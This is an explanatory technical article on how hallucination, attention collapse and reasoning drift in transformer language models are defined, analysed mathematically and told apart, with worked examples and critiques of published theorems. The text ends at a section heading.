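# Hallucination, attention collapse and reasoning drift in transformer language models: how they are defined, detected and told apart

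## The three failures and the parts of a transformer they involve

Nearly all current large language models, including those behind chatbots, are transformers, a type of neural network. These models can write fluently while stating things that nothing supports (hallucination), no longer using text in the prompt (attention collapse), or departing from a line of reasoning that began correctly (reasoning drift). The three terms come from separate lines of research and describe different kinds of thing. Hallucination is a property of the output, attention collapse is a state of the mechanism inside the model, and reasoning drift is a pattern that develops over the length of a text or task.

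### How a transformer produces text

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 24 layers, and the largest GPT-2 model has 48. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector on its own. Both steps add their result to the existing vector instead of replacing it. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

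For the attention step, the layer computes three further vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value flows into the result. Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Collapses*, write the computation in its standard form:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

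Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large, which stabilises the softmax (*Context Collapse*, 2026). The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score in a token's row and divides each result by the row's total, giving the token positive weights that sum to 1. In models that generate text, a token can give weight only to itself and to earlier tokens. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices.

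Suppose that a token has four tokens to draw on, itself included. If the scores are 4, 0, 0 and 0, the softmax gives weights of about 0.95, 0.017, 0.017 and 0.017, and the result is almost entirely the first token's value. If the four scores are equal, each weight is 0.25 and the result is a plain average. Entropy expresses this difference in one number:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the weight on token *i*, and the quantity is called attention entropy. It is about 0.38 bits for the concentrated row and 2 bits for the even row, the maximum for four tokens. Neither a low nor a high value is wrong in itself. Attention should be concentrated when a token depends on one particular number from the prompt, but it may well be spread out when the token depends on the general topic of a paragraph.

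After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after a temperature setting has sharpened or flattened them. Nucleus sampling restricts the draw to the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. The new token joins the input and the calculation runs again, so a mistake becomes part of the context for everything after it. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) point out in *The Map of Misbelief* that errors can compound this way.

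### Two other entropies, and a score for detectors

The same formula, applied to the probabilities of the next token, gives output entropy, which measures the uncertainty in the next-token prediction. This is a different quantity from attention entropy, so a model can spread its attention evenly over a page and still put 99% of its probability on one next token.

Output entropy is an imperfect warning sign because it can be high when a model's probability is split between two wordings of the same answer. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping sampled responses that mean the same and measuring uncertainty over the groups, as Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* In the simplest version, which counts the answers in each group, ten responses that all name Paris in different words have a semantic entropy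 of zero, while ten split evenly between 1998 and 2001 have a semantic entropy of 1 bit.

Any of these numbers can be used to detect failures. The usual measure of a detector's quality is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how common failures are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Agnimo and colleagues therefore also report precision, the share of flagged responses that are errors.

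### One wrong bill

A file records that a customer ordered 12 boxes at £20 each and returned 3, so the bill is 9 × £20 = £180. When a user asks a model for the total, it answers £240, the price of all 12 boxes.

The model can produce the wrong figure in several ways. For example, it may say that the customer returned nothing, which the record contradicts. That answer is an intrinsic hallucination, meaning output that the text in the prompt contradicts or does not support.

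Or the model may answer £180 when given the record alone, and £240 only when the return line is deep in a long file. That dependence on length suggests a problem with how the model handles context. One possible cause is attention dispersion, in which attention spreads over a growing number of tokens until none stands out. But the attention step may have picked up the return line, and a later layer may have failed to use it. The answers alone don't show which happened. To find out, someone has to examine the attention weights or, preferably, change them and see whether the answer changes.

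A third possibility is reasoning drift, in which a model reaches a correct intermediate result and then departs from it. This is visible in the reasoning trace, the intermediate steps that the model writes before its final answer. In this case, the model writes 12 − 3 = 9, but several lines later it multiplies 20 by 12 instead of by 9.

The categories overlap. The record does not support a total of £240, so that answer is a hallucination however the model arrived at it. All three terms can apply at once if attention to the "9" weakens as the trace grows, the next step uses 12 instead, and the final line gives a total that the record contradicts. Each failure can also occur alone. A one-sentence answer can contain a hallucination without a reasoning trace in which drift could occur, and a model can drift during its reasoning, correct the error and finish at £180. Attention can also degenerate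 in a model that still works. Sanyal and colleagues found that attention had lost nearly all its variety in many deep layers of GPT-2 models that still produced text normally.

### Competing definitions of hallucination

Hallucination has the longest history and the most rival definitions of the three terms. In early work on machine translation, it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) treats "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content" as the standard definition and distinguishes two types, intrinsic and extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article says the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary says 2021. An extrinsic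 hallucination is one that a reader cannot check against the source, and Ji and colleagues stress that it may be true and even helpful.

This division assumes a source, but a chatbot often has none. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes a split between factuality and faithfulness. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or invents unverifiable ones. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction, the supplied context, or the rest of the output. The survey's example of the last kind is a model that solves 2x + 3 = 11, correctly reaches 2x = 8, and then writes x = 3. This error resembles the drift in the £240 trace, but the survey classifies it as a hallucination, specifically a "logical inconsistency".

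Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object to the inclusion of factuality. In their view hallucination concerns consistency with what the model had access to, and truth about the world is a separate matter. They keep the two older names and change what the second one refers to:

- An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input context, which includes content that the input does not support.
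- An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, so it lacks support in the knowledge that the model should have.

Their examples show that hallucination, defined this way, is different from factual error. In late 2024, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is wrong, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another example, a document says the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document. A model that describes the collection of a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore produces an extrinsic hallucination.

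The separation is useful in practice because the problems can need different remedies. Declining to answer when uncertain reduces a model's hallucinations but adds no knowledge, whereas access to newer documents can correct outdated facts. The separation is hard to apply, however, because outsiders usually cannot inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by assuming that the data included Wikipedia and by asking about invented entities, so their test of extrinsic hallucination relies on a proxy for the training data.

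Hajji and colleagues give a different, less convincing argument against the factuality–faithfulness split. They claim that under it any factually correct output counts as faithful, even when the context says that Google dates from 2001 and the model correctly answers 1998. But Huang and colleagues define faithfulness against the user's input and the supplied context, so they would class this answer as a context inconsistency. The better argument for the HalluLens pair is that each class is defined by the evidence to check, which is the prompt for one and the training data for the other.

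The shared terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" cause confusion because papers define them differently. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a source text reports that trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun, without saying where, and the summary states that China has started trials. Ji and colleagues call this hallucination extrinsic because the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Under the HalluLens definitions it is intrinsic, because the task was to summarise the text and the text does not support the claim. The HalluLens wording is ambiguous here, since it also describes extrinsic hallucinations as ones that the input can neither support nor refute, which fits the China claim equally well. The classification depends on the evidence the answer should rest on, which for a summary is the supplied text. Agnimo and colleagues, who adopt the HalluLens distinction, apply it this way and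 count unsupported passages in summaries as intrinsic.

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, keep the older usage and define extrinsic hallucination as added content that a reader cannot verify against the source. One paper's rate of "extrinsic hallucination" may therefore include errors that another paper calls intrinsic.

Liu and colleagues try to resolve the dispute by making the choice of evidence explicit. An evaluator has to specify a reference world (what counts as true), a view (which part of it is available to the model) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two conflict). The output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false on those terms. Claims judged "unknown" do not count. Under this definition, the China sentence is a hallucination if the evaluator treats the source as a complete account of events, but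 not if the source may have left things out. The scheme makes disagreements easier to locate but leaves these choices to the evaluator.

### What "attention collapse" refers to

"Attention collapse" is an umbrella term for several conditions in which attention stops carrying useful information between tokens. Some authors use the phrase itself and others use close relatives of it:

- Sanyal and colleagues mean attention matrices in deep layers that come close to rank one, so that nearly all tokens draw on the same mixture of the text.
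- *Analyzing the Mechanism of Attention Collapse in VGGT from a Dynamics Perspective* (2025) applies the phrase to a vision model in whose deeper layers all tokens attend to nearly the same areas of an image.
- *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (2025) uses it for attention entropy close to zero, with each token fixed on very few others.
- *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) discusses rank collapse, in which the vectors of different tokens shrink towards their common mean from layer to layer.
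- *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) separates that collapse over depth from a collapse in width, which affects a single attention matrix as it becomes very large.
- *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes head collapse, an uneven division of work among heads, and links it to attention sinks, tokens that receive much attention whatever their meaning.

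Attention dispersion belongs under the same umbrella, as does prompt-attention decay, a falling share of attention to the original prompt as the output grows.

"Collapse" can refer to entropy or to rank, so some of these conditions are close to opposites. The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has, so a matrix with four identical rows of attention weights has a rank of one. The table shows three attention patterns among four tokens, leaving out the rule that a token cannot attend to later tokens.

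| Pattern | Entropy of each row | Rank | Name in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token attends only to itself | 0 bits | 4 | "Benign" collapse in *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* |
| All tokens attend only to the first | 0 bits | 1 | "Malignant" collapse in *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* |
| All tokens attend evenly to all four | 2 bits | 1 | Attention collapse as Sanyal and colleagues interpret it |

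A rank near one shows that the rows resemble each other, but they could all spread their attention evenly or all fix on the same token. When entropy is low, the rows could fix on the same token or on different ones. A report of "attention collapse" that gives only one of the two measurements is therefore incomplete.

### What "reasoning drift" refers to

Reasoning drift is the movement of a reasoning trace or a long task away from the question, the evidence or its own earlier correct steps. The literature offers several versions, which differ in the point from which the text departs:

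- Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025), in *Think Right, Not More*, use "reasoning drift" for a fact-checking model that backtracks from an accurate line of reasoning because it misreads diverse evidence.
- *Answer Engineering* (2026) calls it "prompt and stem drift" when a trace gradually loses the constraints and details of the original task.
- *SIFT* (2025) uses "factual drift" for the misreading, overlooking or invention of key information in the prompt.
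- *Think or Not?* (2025) reports "information drift", a growing distance between the generated reasoning and the correct solution as the reasoning gets longer.
- *When Thinking Drifts* (2025) describes "visual thinking drift", in which reasoning about a video sounds logical but no longer rests on what the video shows.

Factual drift does not have to develop over time. A model that misreads the prompt in the first line of its output meets the definition. The definition also includes invented information, so some factual drift is intrinsic hallucination.

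Even the narrowest definition is hard to apply. Chungkham and colleagues illustrate theirs with a claim that money sent home by Kenyans abroad exceeded 400 billion Kenyan shillings in 2021. One piece of evidence repeats that figure and another gives 3,718 million US dollars, which is roughly the same amount, but the model classifies the evidence as conflicting. The reasoning they print starts with this misreading, so it has no accurate step to backtrack from. Their estimate that reasoning drift affects about 34% of the claims in QuanTemp, a collection of numerical claims, may therefore mix traces that went wrong midway with traces that were wrong from the start.

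### Where published taxonomies place the three

None of the hallucination taxonomies discussed here treats hallucination, attention collapse and reasoning drift as three separate categories, though others in the literature may. They usually put faulty reasoning under hallucination, as Huang and colleagues do with their equation, and mention attention, if at all, among the causes. Bang and colleagues list the attention mechanism as one possible source of hallucination, alongside gaps in the training data and the choice of decoding method. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, likewise lists logical inconsistencies among the types of hallucination and architectural flaws among the causes.

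Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, go furthest in this direction. Their 11 categories of hallucination include contradiction within the output, which covers flawed reasoning, and structural incoherence, which covers repetitive text. Looping, the repetition of the same text or step without progress, therefore also counts as hallucination. They trained detectors on about 90,000 examples, most of them correct texts into which GPT-4o had inserted an error of a chosen type. On a test set built in a similar way and then checked by hand, the main detector distinguished hallucinated from sound output with 89.1% accuracy and chose the right fine-grained label 83.05% of the time.

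This detector noticeably confused some categories, including contradiction with the input and contradiction within the output. The £240 bill fits both, since its total conflicts with the record and with the model's own "12 − 3 = 9". A taxonomy that allows only one label per error would leave out one of these correct descriptions.

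## Mathematical results on why the failures occur

Several research groups have tried to explain these failures mathematically. They make simplifying assumptions about the training data or the attention step and prove that some failure must follow. The proofs about hallucination concern the statistics of learning and hold for any language model, whether or not it is a transformer. The proofs about attention concern the softmax and the stacking of layers. The usual argument for reasoning drift is a short probability calculation.

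### Generating and classifying

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) links hallucination to the simpler task of judging whether a given response is valid. It proves that a model must generate errors if its probabilities poorly separate valid responses from errors.

The theorem is about base models. A base model has completed pretraining, in which it learns to imitate a large body of text, but not post-training, which turns it into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues assume that every plausible response to a prompt is either valid or an error, and that the training text contains only valid responses. Real training text contains mistakes, and they expect higher error rates there. They then imagine a test in which half the items are valid responses from the training distribution and half are random errors. The model itself acts as the classifier: a response passes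 as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/K, where K is the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt. The result is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |\mathcal{V}_c|}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its misclassification rate on the "is it valid?" test. The fraction is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to responses above the threshold and the total probability that the training distribution gives them.

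A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid responses to wrong ones is about 0.005. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of the test and δ is 0.01, the model must generate errors at least 18% of the time.

The proof covers the two ways the classifier can fail. If it accepts an error, the model gave that error a probability above 1/K, while the test gives it a weight of at most 1/(2K), so the error adds at least twice as much to the generator's error rate as to the classifier's. If it rejects a valid response, the model gave too little probability to valid text. A calibrated model has to put the missing probability on other responses below the threshold. Valid responses there can account for only a little of it, so the rest goes to errors.

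The theorem therefore guarantees errors only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard pretraining objective makes it small, because if δ were not zero, rescaling all the probabilities above the threshold would reduce the loss. A model can avoid errors by giving up calibration. Suppose the training text answers birthday questions with a date 90% of the time and with "I don't know" 10% of the time. A model that always says "I don't know" has a δ of 0.9, and the theorem allows it an error rate of zero.

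The same reduction covers errors that come from a weak model instead of missing facts. A trigram model predicts each word from the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same prompt with "He", it uses only "out of", so it cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that its error rate is at least one half when the two prompts are equally common. The deciding word is in the prompt but the model has no access to it, so the wrong pronoun is an intrinsic hallucination with a known structural cause.

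### Facts that appear once in training

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the bound takes a form that someone could in principle check against a data set. Kalai and colleagues assume that the correct answer to each prompt is random and independent of the others, that there is only one way to write it, and that test prompts come from the same distribution as the N training examples. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

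$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

K is again the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt, and δ is the miscalibration. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that are answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. It is based on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly 20%. In the same way, the singleton rate estimates how often a model will be asked a question whose answer was not in its training data. The training data holds no information about these answers, so the proof can treat them as if they were drawn at random after training, and no classifier can beat chance on them. The misclassification rate is therefore at least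 about half the share of unseen facts, and the general theorem multiplies this rate by 2, which gives the full share.

Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated algorithm that memorises every fact in its training data, including those that appear only once. Its error rate comes close to the lower bound, but all its errors concern facts absent from that data, so the singletons are not themselves the facts that the model gets wrong. The singleton rate is a share of training statements, not of people. If 80 of 100 training statements give Einstein's birthday and the other 20 each give the birthday of a different person, 20 of the 21 people are singletons, but the rate is 20%.

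The correction for sample size is large. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% for 100 million training examples and about 8% for one million. For 10,000 examples, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training can move a model away from calibration, so these theorems do not explain why assistants still hallucinate. To explain that, Kalai and colleagues examine the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p*, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined were graded this way. The exception, WildBench,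 uses a ten-point rubric, which might still rank an abstention below a response that contains hallucinations.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the expected score of an answer is

$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p)\cdot 3 = 4p - 3$$

The expected score from answering is zero at *p* = 0.75. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6, so answering raises the expected score only above the stated threshold. The September 2025 text of the paper prints the penalty at this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would raise the expected score at any confidence above two thirds.

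The argument also applies to models with a search tool, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing. But it only identifies the best strategy for a test-taker that knows the marking scheme and is trying to maximize its score. Whether training against such benchmarks has taught models to guess is an empirical question that the proof does not answer.

### Disputes over truth and inevitability

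*Innovation* (2026) objects that the framework Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, which the 2025 theorems extend, has no semantic notion of truth. In that framework, a fact is a statement that belongs to the distribution of documents from which the training data comes. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia is a hallucination, even if it is correct. This is close to the HalluLens idea of extrinsic hallucination but very different from ordinary factual error. The objection applies less to the 2025 version, which lets the analyst decide which plausible responses count as errors, but this requires assuming that the training text contains none of them.

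The other dispute is about whether hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues argue that it is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system that answers questions using a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that no computable model can avoid hallucination. In an argument from computability theory, they list all models and all inputs, and define the correct answer to input number *i* as something other than the output of model number *i*. Every model is then wrong at least once.

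The logic is valid, but the "truth" here is a function built to contradict the models, with no connection to facts about the world. "I don't know" is also a wrong answer under this construction. If hallucination means output that the evidence does not support, abstaining is not hallucination, and the database system remains a counterexample.

Mohsin and colleagues give a more natural example, the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. A model that always answers yes or no must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would produce an algorithm that solves the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. This proof also assumes that the model cannot abstain.

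Two of their other results need correcting. One theorem states that each model fails on infinitely many inputs, but the printed proof assigns input *k* to model number *k* mod (*k* + 1), which always equals *k*, so it establishes only one failure per model. An assignment that keeps returning to every model (0, then 0, 1, then 0, 1, 2 and so on) would fix this. Another theorem states that a learner of *m* unrelated yes-or-no facts needs on the order of $(m/\varepsilon^2)\log(m/\eta)$ examples to reduce its error to ε, with a chance η of failing. For small ε this is too many if the examples are correct and all facts are equally likely to come up, because about $m \ln(m/\eta)$ examples are then enough to show every fact at least once, and a learner that memorises them makes no errors.

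### Rank collapse in attention layers

The proofs about hallucination mostly don't cover what happens inside a transformer. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) studied how repeated attention changes the tokens' vectors. They started with a network that has only attention layers, without feed-forward networks or skip connections, which add each step's result to the existing vector.

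Let *X* be the matrix of hidden states with one row per token, and let res(*X*) be what remains after subtracting from every row the one vector that fits all of them best. If all tokens have the same vector, res(*X*) is zero. For a network with *L* layers and *H* heads per layer, the theorem states that

$$\|\text{res}(X^{L})\| \le \left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}\right)^{\frac{3^{L}-1}{2}} \|\text{res}(X)\|^{3^{L}}$$

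where β is an upper limit on the size of the weight matrices and $d_{qk}$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The exponent $3^L$ makes the collapse very fast. If the bracket equals 1 and the residual starts at 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. If the residual starts at 2, the bound rises to 8 and then 512, so it gives no guarantee. Dong and colleagues report that collapse was widespread in their experiments even where the bound did not guarantee it.

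The cube comes from multiplying three small differences between token vectors. Attention scores are products of these vectors, so when the vectors differ by a small amount, the part of the scores that varies from one token's row to the next is of the order of that amount squared. Each token therefore takes almost the same weighted average of the token vectors. This averaging multiplies by the small differences once more, so the remaining difference between tokens is of the order of the original amount cubed.

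Working transformers do not behave like this, and Dong and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to skip connections, which let information bypass any number of layers, including all of them. They prove only that there are infinitely many settings of the weights for which the residual does not shrink, and their example sets the value matrices to zero, which switches attention off. They leave a tight lower bound for realistic weights as an open problem. Feed-forward networks enter the bound as an extra factor in the bracket, so stronger ones may slow the collapse, but the bound does not guarantee this. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector, does not prevent collapse in their analysis.

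Dong and colleagues tested the theory on three trained language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, using 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. All three collapsed rapidly without skip connections. The feed-forward networks did not seem to help, but the researchers caution that removing the skip connections also gave those networks inputs unlike any in their training.

The theorem concerns hidden states, not the attention matrices that Sanyal and colleagues measured in GPT-2. It also doesn't cover attention-entropy collapse, which accompanies unstable training. Later work proposed that attention sinks limit the kind of over-mixing the theorem describes.

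### Representational collapse in long sequences

In rank collapse, the token vectors within one text become alike as the number of layers grows. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) describes representational collapse, a loss of information that grows with the length of the text. Two different prompts produce almost the same final vector for their last token. The model predicts the next token from that vector alone, so it can't respond to the two prompts differently.

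Their theorem compares a text with a copy in which the last token appears once more. It assumes that the tokens' vectors are bounded and that the influence of position on attention fades to zero with distance. Under these assumptions, the difference between the last tokens' final vectors shrinks to zero as the text grows. In the first layer, both last tokens start from the same vector and attend to nearly the same tokens. The extra token's share of attention shrinks towards zero and the other tokens' shares converge between the two texts, so the layer's outputs for the two last tokens nearly agree. The same argument applies at every later layer. The proof needs the repeated token because skip connections would otherwise carry the difference between the two last tokens through to the end.

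Many models compute in bf16, a 16-bit number format whose limited precision can make two slightly different vectors identical. If a model is counting the ones in a long string and the vectors for *n* ones and *n* + 1 ones have become identical, it gives the same count for both, so at least one count is wrong. In Google's Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found that the gap between such vectors came near the limit of machine precision at around 50 repeated digits. The gap shrank more slowly when the digits varied, and a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

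They also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero. It began to answer "one" when the string reached a length of about 300. The theorem does not cover this task, because the competing strings end in different digits. A hint that the answer was not necessarily a one improved the results considerably, so some information about the zero was still recoverable.

The assumption that position information fades also matters. Barbero and colleagues give an example with two sets of attention scores, one alternating 1, 0, 1, 0 and the other 0, 1, 0, 1. The total difference between the resulting weights is about 0.92 at any length, out of a maximum of 2, so position information that does not fade could keep two prompts distinguishable.

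Another theorem in the paper gives an upper bound on how much an input token can influence the final vector. The bound is a sum over all the routes through the layers by which information can travel from that token to the last position. Early tokens have many such routes and the last token has only one, which may be why Gemini did better at reporting the first digit of a string than the last. But the bound does not show how much influence a token actually has, and its derivation treats the attention weights as independent of the input.

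### Softmax dispersion

Attention can also fail to focus on a single important token. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if all attention scores lie between fixed limits, the weight on every token falls in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of tokens *n* grows, an effect called attention dispersion.

A slightly sharper bound than theirs follows from the softmax formula. Let the highest score be *M* and let every other score be at most Δ lower. The largest weight is then

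$$w_{\max} = \frac{e^{M}}{e^{M} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j}} \;\le\; \frac{e^{M}}{e^{M} + (n-1)\,e^{M-\Delta}} = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n - 1}$$

where the sum runs over the other *n* − 1 tokens. With Δ = 8, $e^{\Delta}$ is about 2,981. At 1,000 tokens the largest possible weight is 2,981/3,980, or about 0.75. At 100,000 tokens it is 2,981/102,980, or about 0.03. If a head has to find the line that records the three returned boxes, a gap that was ample in a short file leaves almost nothing in a long one.

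Veličković and colleagues show that an ordinary transformer always satisfies the assumption of fixed limits on the scores. The vocabulary is finite, so the input vectors lie within a bounded region. Feed-forward networks map bounded regions to bounded regions because they are continuous functions, and attention only averages, so the scores stay bounded at every layer and for every length. As the text grows, dispersion must therefore eventually occur in every head that attends to the whole text. They also prove that dispersion can force wrong outputs on some inputs.

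"Eventually" can mean only at very long input lengths. Veličković and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in each head of two Gemma models, using a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B the gap averaged 5.69 and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. In Gemma 7B it averaged 5.82, with a maximum of 32.74. The table puts the Gemma 2B values into the bound, assuming the gaps stay the same at other lengths.

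| Score gap Δ | Largest possible weight at 1,000 tokens | Largest possible weight at 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5.69 (average head) | 0.23 | 0.003 |
| 8 (worked example) | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 14.78 (largest gap) | over 0.99 | 0.96 |

The average head cannot single out one token even in a short text, but the head with the largest gap could still do so at 100,000 tokens. Keeping the weight at 0.75 as the text grows from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens requires the gap to rise from 8 to about 12.6, or 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length. Mohsin and colleagues use the same logarithmic growth to argue that usable context grows more slowly than nominal context.

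Veličković and colleagues observed dispersion in a small model with one attention head, which they trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head focused sharply on the right item at the training sizes, but its attention began to spread early as they kept doubling the size of the set. They propose adjusting the softmax temperature during use, which keeps attention sharper for longer but does not remove the limit. The theorem does not cover heads that attend only to a short window of text, or "hard" attention, which always selects the top-scoring token. It limits only the weight on any single token, so a head can still collect the same information from many tokens that each carry a copy.

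### Compounding errors

The standard argument about drift applies to any process with many steps. Suppose that each step of a reasoning trace has a probability ε of going wrong, that errors at different steps are independent, and that one error spoils the result. The probability that all *T* steps are right is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{T}$$

If each step has the same independent probability ε of error, the probability that all *T* steps are correct is (1 − ε)^*T*. For ε = 0.01, this is about 0.37 over 100 steps and about 0.00004 over 1,000. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, describe this as a common argument for pessimism about long outputs and reject its assumptions.

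When a model can correct its errors, an error is no longer final and the steps are no longer independent, because a later step depends on whether an earlier one failed. If a correct trace goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step and a wrong one recovers with probability 0.1, the share of traces on the right track settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 0.91. The gain depends heavily on the recovery rate. With a recovery probability of 0.001, the share after 100 steps is about 0.39, only slightly above the 0.37 expected without correction.

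Errors may also cluster in particular problems. If half of all problems are easy and cause no errors, and the other half have an error rate of 2% per step, the average is still 1%. But the share of traces with no error after 100 steps is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.57. Differences in difficulty between problems always raise this share, as long as the average error rate stays the same and steps within one problem remain independent.

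Arbuzov and colleagues add that only a few tokens decide whether an answer is right. If 10 of the 100 steps matter, the success rate at ε = 0.01 is about 0.90. But the decisive steps may well be harder than the rest, and a 5% error rate on each would lower the success rate to about 0.60. They also argue that errors on these tokens differ from one sample to the next, which would explain why taking the most common answer from several samples works so well. Even if only 37% of the samples are right, the correct answer wins the vote when the wrong samples are spread across many different answers.

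The formula can also overestimate the probability of no error. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) models a per-step error that grows as irrelevant context accumulates. The correct token's advantage shrinks, and the error probability in a choice between it and a single competitor approaches one half. This limit assumes normally distributed noise in the scores. Even if ε rises only from 1% to 3%, evenly over 100 steps, the probability of no error is about 0.13, compared with 0.37 at a constant 1%.

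Choosing a value for ε raises a related difficulty. Models learn from correct text but generate from their own output, a mismatch called exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) argues that perplexity, a standard measure of prediction quality, reflects only the average error per step and not how errors accumulate because of this mismatch. An ε estimated on clean text may therefore be too low for step 80 of a trace that already contains a mistake.

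### From a theorem to one wrong answer

None of these results can identify what went wrong in the £240 bill. The singleton bound does not apply, because the record of the order is in the prompt, so the model did not need to remember it from training. The dispersion bound only limits the weight one head could give to the return line in a long file, and another head with a larger score gap may have given it enough weight. If the model wrote out 100 steps with an error rate of 1% each, about 63% of such traces would contain an error under the formula's assumptions, but this figure does not show whether this trace contains one or at which step.

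The hallucination theorems give a lower bound on an error rate, and the attention theorems give an upper bound on the information a head or a vector can carry. Both hold for a class of models or texts under stated assumptions. If the lower bound for birthdays is 18%, a base model will get at least about 180 of 1,000 wrong on average. Any one of those dates may be wrong because the fact was missing from the training data, the data contained a mistake, or sampling picked an unlikely token.

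## Question-answering experiments on hallucination

When a model gives a wrong birthday, an outsider usually can't tell why, because the training data is not public. Question-answering experiments avoid this problem by controlling the evidence, so the experimenter knows which response it supports. The experimenter asks about something that does not exist, or supplies a passage that lacks the answer or contradicts common knowledge. With the £240 bill, for example, an experimenter could delete the line about the returned boxes and ask how many the customer sent back. The only supported response would be that the record does not include the number.

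### Names that refer to nothing

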